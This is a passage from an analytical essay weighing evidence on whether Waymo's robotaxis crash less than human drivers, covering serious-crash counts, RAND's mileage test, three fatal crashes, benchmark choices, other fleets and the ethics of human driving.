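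The count of three serious crashes is less certain, so the 95 percent reduction based on it should be given less weight than its precision suggests. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report records a death or an incapacitating injury, and it marks the case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. Reyes found four Waymo crashes between June 2025 and July 2026 labelled as serious with hospitalisation in the federal data, and Teoh and colleagues found two serious ones in driverless operation up to 2024. Adding all six would bring the total to nine and lower the estimated reduction from 95 percent to 84. This is probably too pessimistic, since police may have judged some of the injuries less severe and Waymo may already have counted others.

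Quartz reports other common criticisms, including that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance and that most of the data come from Waymo. The mapping limits where the result applies. Reliance on Waymo is harder to avoid, because even Teoh and colleagues used its crash reports and mileage. Waymo has legal reasons to report honestly, and it publishes the identification number of each crash so that others can repeat the calculation. An audit of its mileage would strengthen the case.

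Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, also argues that there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes, an objection that does not depend on Waymo's figures being wrong. Waymo replies that cities can pursue several remedies at once, and that automatic emergency braking can prevent only about a quarter of crashes.

Safer cars could also increase the number of crashes if they added enough traffic. At Waymo's injury crash rate, a robotaxi would have to drive more than about 5.6 miles for each mile of human driving it replaces to cause more injury crashes than it prevents. Empty trips between passengers will not add nearly that much driving. But a robotaxi that takes a passenger off a train replaces no human driving, so every mile adds a little risk. Teoh and colleagues say extra traffic could reduce or even reverse the benefit.

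### How many miles would settle the question of deaths?

Deaths are too rare to study in the same way. In 2016 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. Americans were then dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The formula for pilotless airliners applies here too. Because *e*^(−3) is about 5 percent, a fleet with the same death rate would have a 5 percent chance of driving 275 million miles (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million) without a death. Driving that far without a death would therefore show, with 95 percent confidence, that a fleet's rate was below 1.09. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover the distance. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes RAND's conclusion that developers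 "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before they put the cars on sale.

Waymo reached about 275 million miles in the summer of 2026, but Reyes counted three fatal crashes involving its cars up to the end of August.

| Date | Place | What happened, according to early accounts |
|---|---|---|
| January 19, 2025 | San Francisco | A speeding car hit several vehicles, including an empty Waymo stopped at a red light |
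| September 14, 2025 | Tempe, Arizona | A motorcyclist hit a Waymo that was slowing to turn, and another car then hit him |
| August 7, 2026 | Dallas | An SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him into the path of an empty Waymo |

NBC Bay Area called the San Francisco crash the first fatal one involving a driverless car. Humanoid Liability, a website about robots and the law, puts the other car's speed at about 95 miles an hour. In Tempe, the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian crossing a driveway, according to the company's report to the regulator, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11713*. Tempe Police's *Timeline Shows 19-Year-Old at Tempe Tavern Before Fatal Hit-and-Run* (2025) says that the second car hit the motorcyclist seconds later and that its driver left the scene. In Dallas, an SUV struck a pedestrian and threw him into a Waymo, Ardary (2026) reported in *Dallas pedestrian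 dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*. The crash that ended Cruise's service began in much the same way, but Waymo says its car detected the man and slowed, and touched him at about 5 miles an hour.

By these accounts, a human driver in Waymo's place would probably not have saved any of the three. The crashes still belong in Waymo's record, because the human figures also include drivers who were hit while stopped at a red light. Three deaths raise the mileage required by RAND's test to about 711 million before anyone could be 95 percent confident that the fleet's death rate was below 1.09 per 100 million miles. At about 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach that total in the second half of 2028 if nobody else died.

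The data collected by Teoh and colleagues allow a fairer comparison, because they leave out freeways and count every vehicle in a fatal crash, as Waymo's record does. Human drivers in the same cities were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been involved in about six fatal crashes by the end of June 2026, and they were involved in two. A fleet no safer than human drivers would do that well about 6 percent of the time. Including the Dallas crash and the miles driven by the end of August raises that chance to about 10 percent.

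The evidence on deaths is encouraging but inconclusive, and one bad month could change it. Wong (2026), in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*, reported that a crash involving two Waymo cars on November 16 had left one person with life-threatening injuries. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars have driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

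Schneier describes two opposing arguments that compare driverless cars to a medical trial. A neurosurgeon wrote in The New York Times that doctors stop a trial early when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be wrong. A critic who co-wrote the book *Driving Intelligence* replied that regulators would have halted a drug trial after so many deaths. Schneier finds both compelling, but the second is much weaker. Patients die in many trials of useful drugs, so researchers check whether more die with the drug than without it. The neurosurgeon's comparison also has a weakness, because a trial assigns patients to a treatment at random, whereas Waymo chooses where its cars drive and when to keep them off the road.

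### Which human should the car have to beat?

The average driver is a low standard in one respect, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo rejected a comparison with "drivers at their worst" and looked for a benchmark based on a safe driver. It now compares its record with the average, and says this is because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated. It also argues that the average is the right comparison for measuring the effect its cars have on the road today.

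Both comparisons are legitimate, but they suit different decisions. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis should compare them with the average driver, because they will replace trips by all sorts of drivers, while a careful driver deciding whether to ride in one should compare it with their own driving.

The Swiss Re results cover one part of this second comparison, the newer cars. Waymo had 90 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92 percent fewer than the average driver. Its claim rate was therefore 10 percent of the newer cars' rate and 8 percent of the average, so the newer cars had about a fifth fewer claims than average. There is no similar figure for attentive, sober drivers, so the table is based on the assumption that they have half as many injury crashes as the average driver. It shows how much each change of comparison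 group would reduce Waymo's advantage.

| Change to the comparison | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| People drive newer cars | 3.02 | 0.67 | 78% |
| Somebody is in every Waymo car | 3.77 | 0.93 | 75% |
| No correction for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 0.67 | 74% |
| People are sober and attentive (assumed) | 1.89 | 0.67 | 64% |
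| All except the missing correction | 1.51 | 0.93 | 38% |
| All of them | 1.03 | 0.93 | 9% |

No single change comes close to removing the advantage, so it is safe to conclude that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the average driver on the streets where they operate. The advantage over a careful person in a modern car is probably real but smaller, and its size depends on an untested assumption. In the simulated emergencies described earlier, Waymo's software avoided only slightly more crashes than a model of a permanently attentive driver.

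Driverless cars can also be compared with professional drivers. The newsletter Changing Lanes quotes Impact NYC, which found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes overall than New York's existing taxis and hired cars but "a significantly higher rate of crashes with a serious injury or fatality". The newsletter rejects the finding. It is fragile, because Waymo's record comes from other cities and contains very few serious crashes. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) compared drivers within San Francisco and found that driverless Waymo cars crashed less often than people driving for ride-hailing services.

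### Other companies' cars

Chen and Shladover also found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed significantly more often than the human drivers, in the same city and with much the same kind of technology. So never drinking or looking at a phone is not enough to make a driverless car safer than a person. Test cars with a human backup had about the same crash rate as Uber drivers and a higher one than driverless Waymo cars. This slightly supports the fifth premise, that a human backup is no safer, but the researchers pooled test cars from several companies, so the difference may come from the software.

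No similar comparison exists for the other American fleets. IIHS points out that Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage and the other companies do not. Zoox reported 53 crashes between 2021 and 2024 in the data Teoh and colleagues used, 10 of them serious enough that a person might have reported them to the police. Without Zoox's mileage, nobody can tell whether 10 is many or few. Tesla opened its robotaxi service after the period Teoh and colleagues studied, and the safety figures it gave the Senate come from cars with a person supervising, so they don't show how safe its cars are without one.

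Jang's method compares the proportions of different crash types, so it needs no mileage data. When Jang excluded the company with the most crashes, the remaining driverless cars still seldom rear-ended other vehicles, though the numbers were small. This suggests that different companies' cars crash in similar ways. But the method cannot show whether driverless cars crash less often than people, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same proportions.

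Even less is known about the safety of the driverless taxis that Baidu and other companies run in China. American reporting rules do not apply to them, so neither Teoh and colleagues nor Jang could include them. A fair test would need crash reports, mileage and a human benchmark from a city such as Wuhan, where traffic differs from that of Phoenix. Waymo's result shows that a driverless fleet can have far fewer crashes than people do, but it cannot be assumed to apply to other companies, and Teoh and colleagues warn that it may not hold in the next places where Waymo operates.

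### Would it then be wrong to drive?

Sparrow and Howard's case against human driving, in "When Human Beings Are Like Drunk Robots", depends on such results. The law forbids drunk driving because it exposes other people to a risk that the driver could easily avoid. Sparrow and Howard argue that once a driverless car endangers others less than a sober driver does, the sober driver is also exposing people to an avoidable risk. Nobody would allow a robot on the road if it drove as badly as a drunk person, and an ordinary human driver would be in the same position compared with a safer machine.

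The figures give some support to the comparison with drunk driving. NHTSA estimates that a driver at the usual American alcohol limit is about four times as likely to crash as a sober one. According to Waymo's figures, the average human driver has 5.6 times as many injury crashes as its cars, and about 13 times as many crashes that injure pedestrians, who gain nothing from the journey.

Careful drivers who object to being judged by the average could make the same objection to alcohol limits, which also apply to people who believe they drive well after three drinks. A stronger objection is that a drunk person can usually get home some other way, while most Americans live where no driverless car operates. The argument also holds only if the driverless car is safer on the road in question, and Waymo's record does not cover freeways or snow. For now, the argument could apply at most to someone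 in a city such as Phoenix who could just as easily take a robotaxi across town, and even there the evidence on deaths is incomplete.

RAND has since used models to argue that a car that drives only slightly better than people should go on the road early, because waiting for a much better one would lead to more deaths. This is compatible with Sparrow and Howard's view of when companies may sell driverless cars, since both require the car to drive better than people first. Waymo has 271 million miles of evidence that its cars meet this condition on city streets. A company that keeps its driverless mileage secret may meet it too, but the public cannot check.
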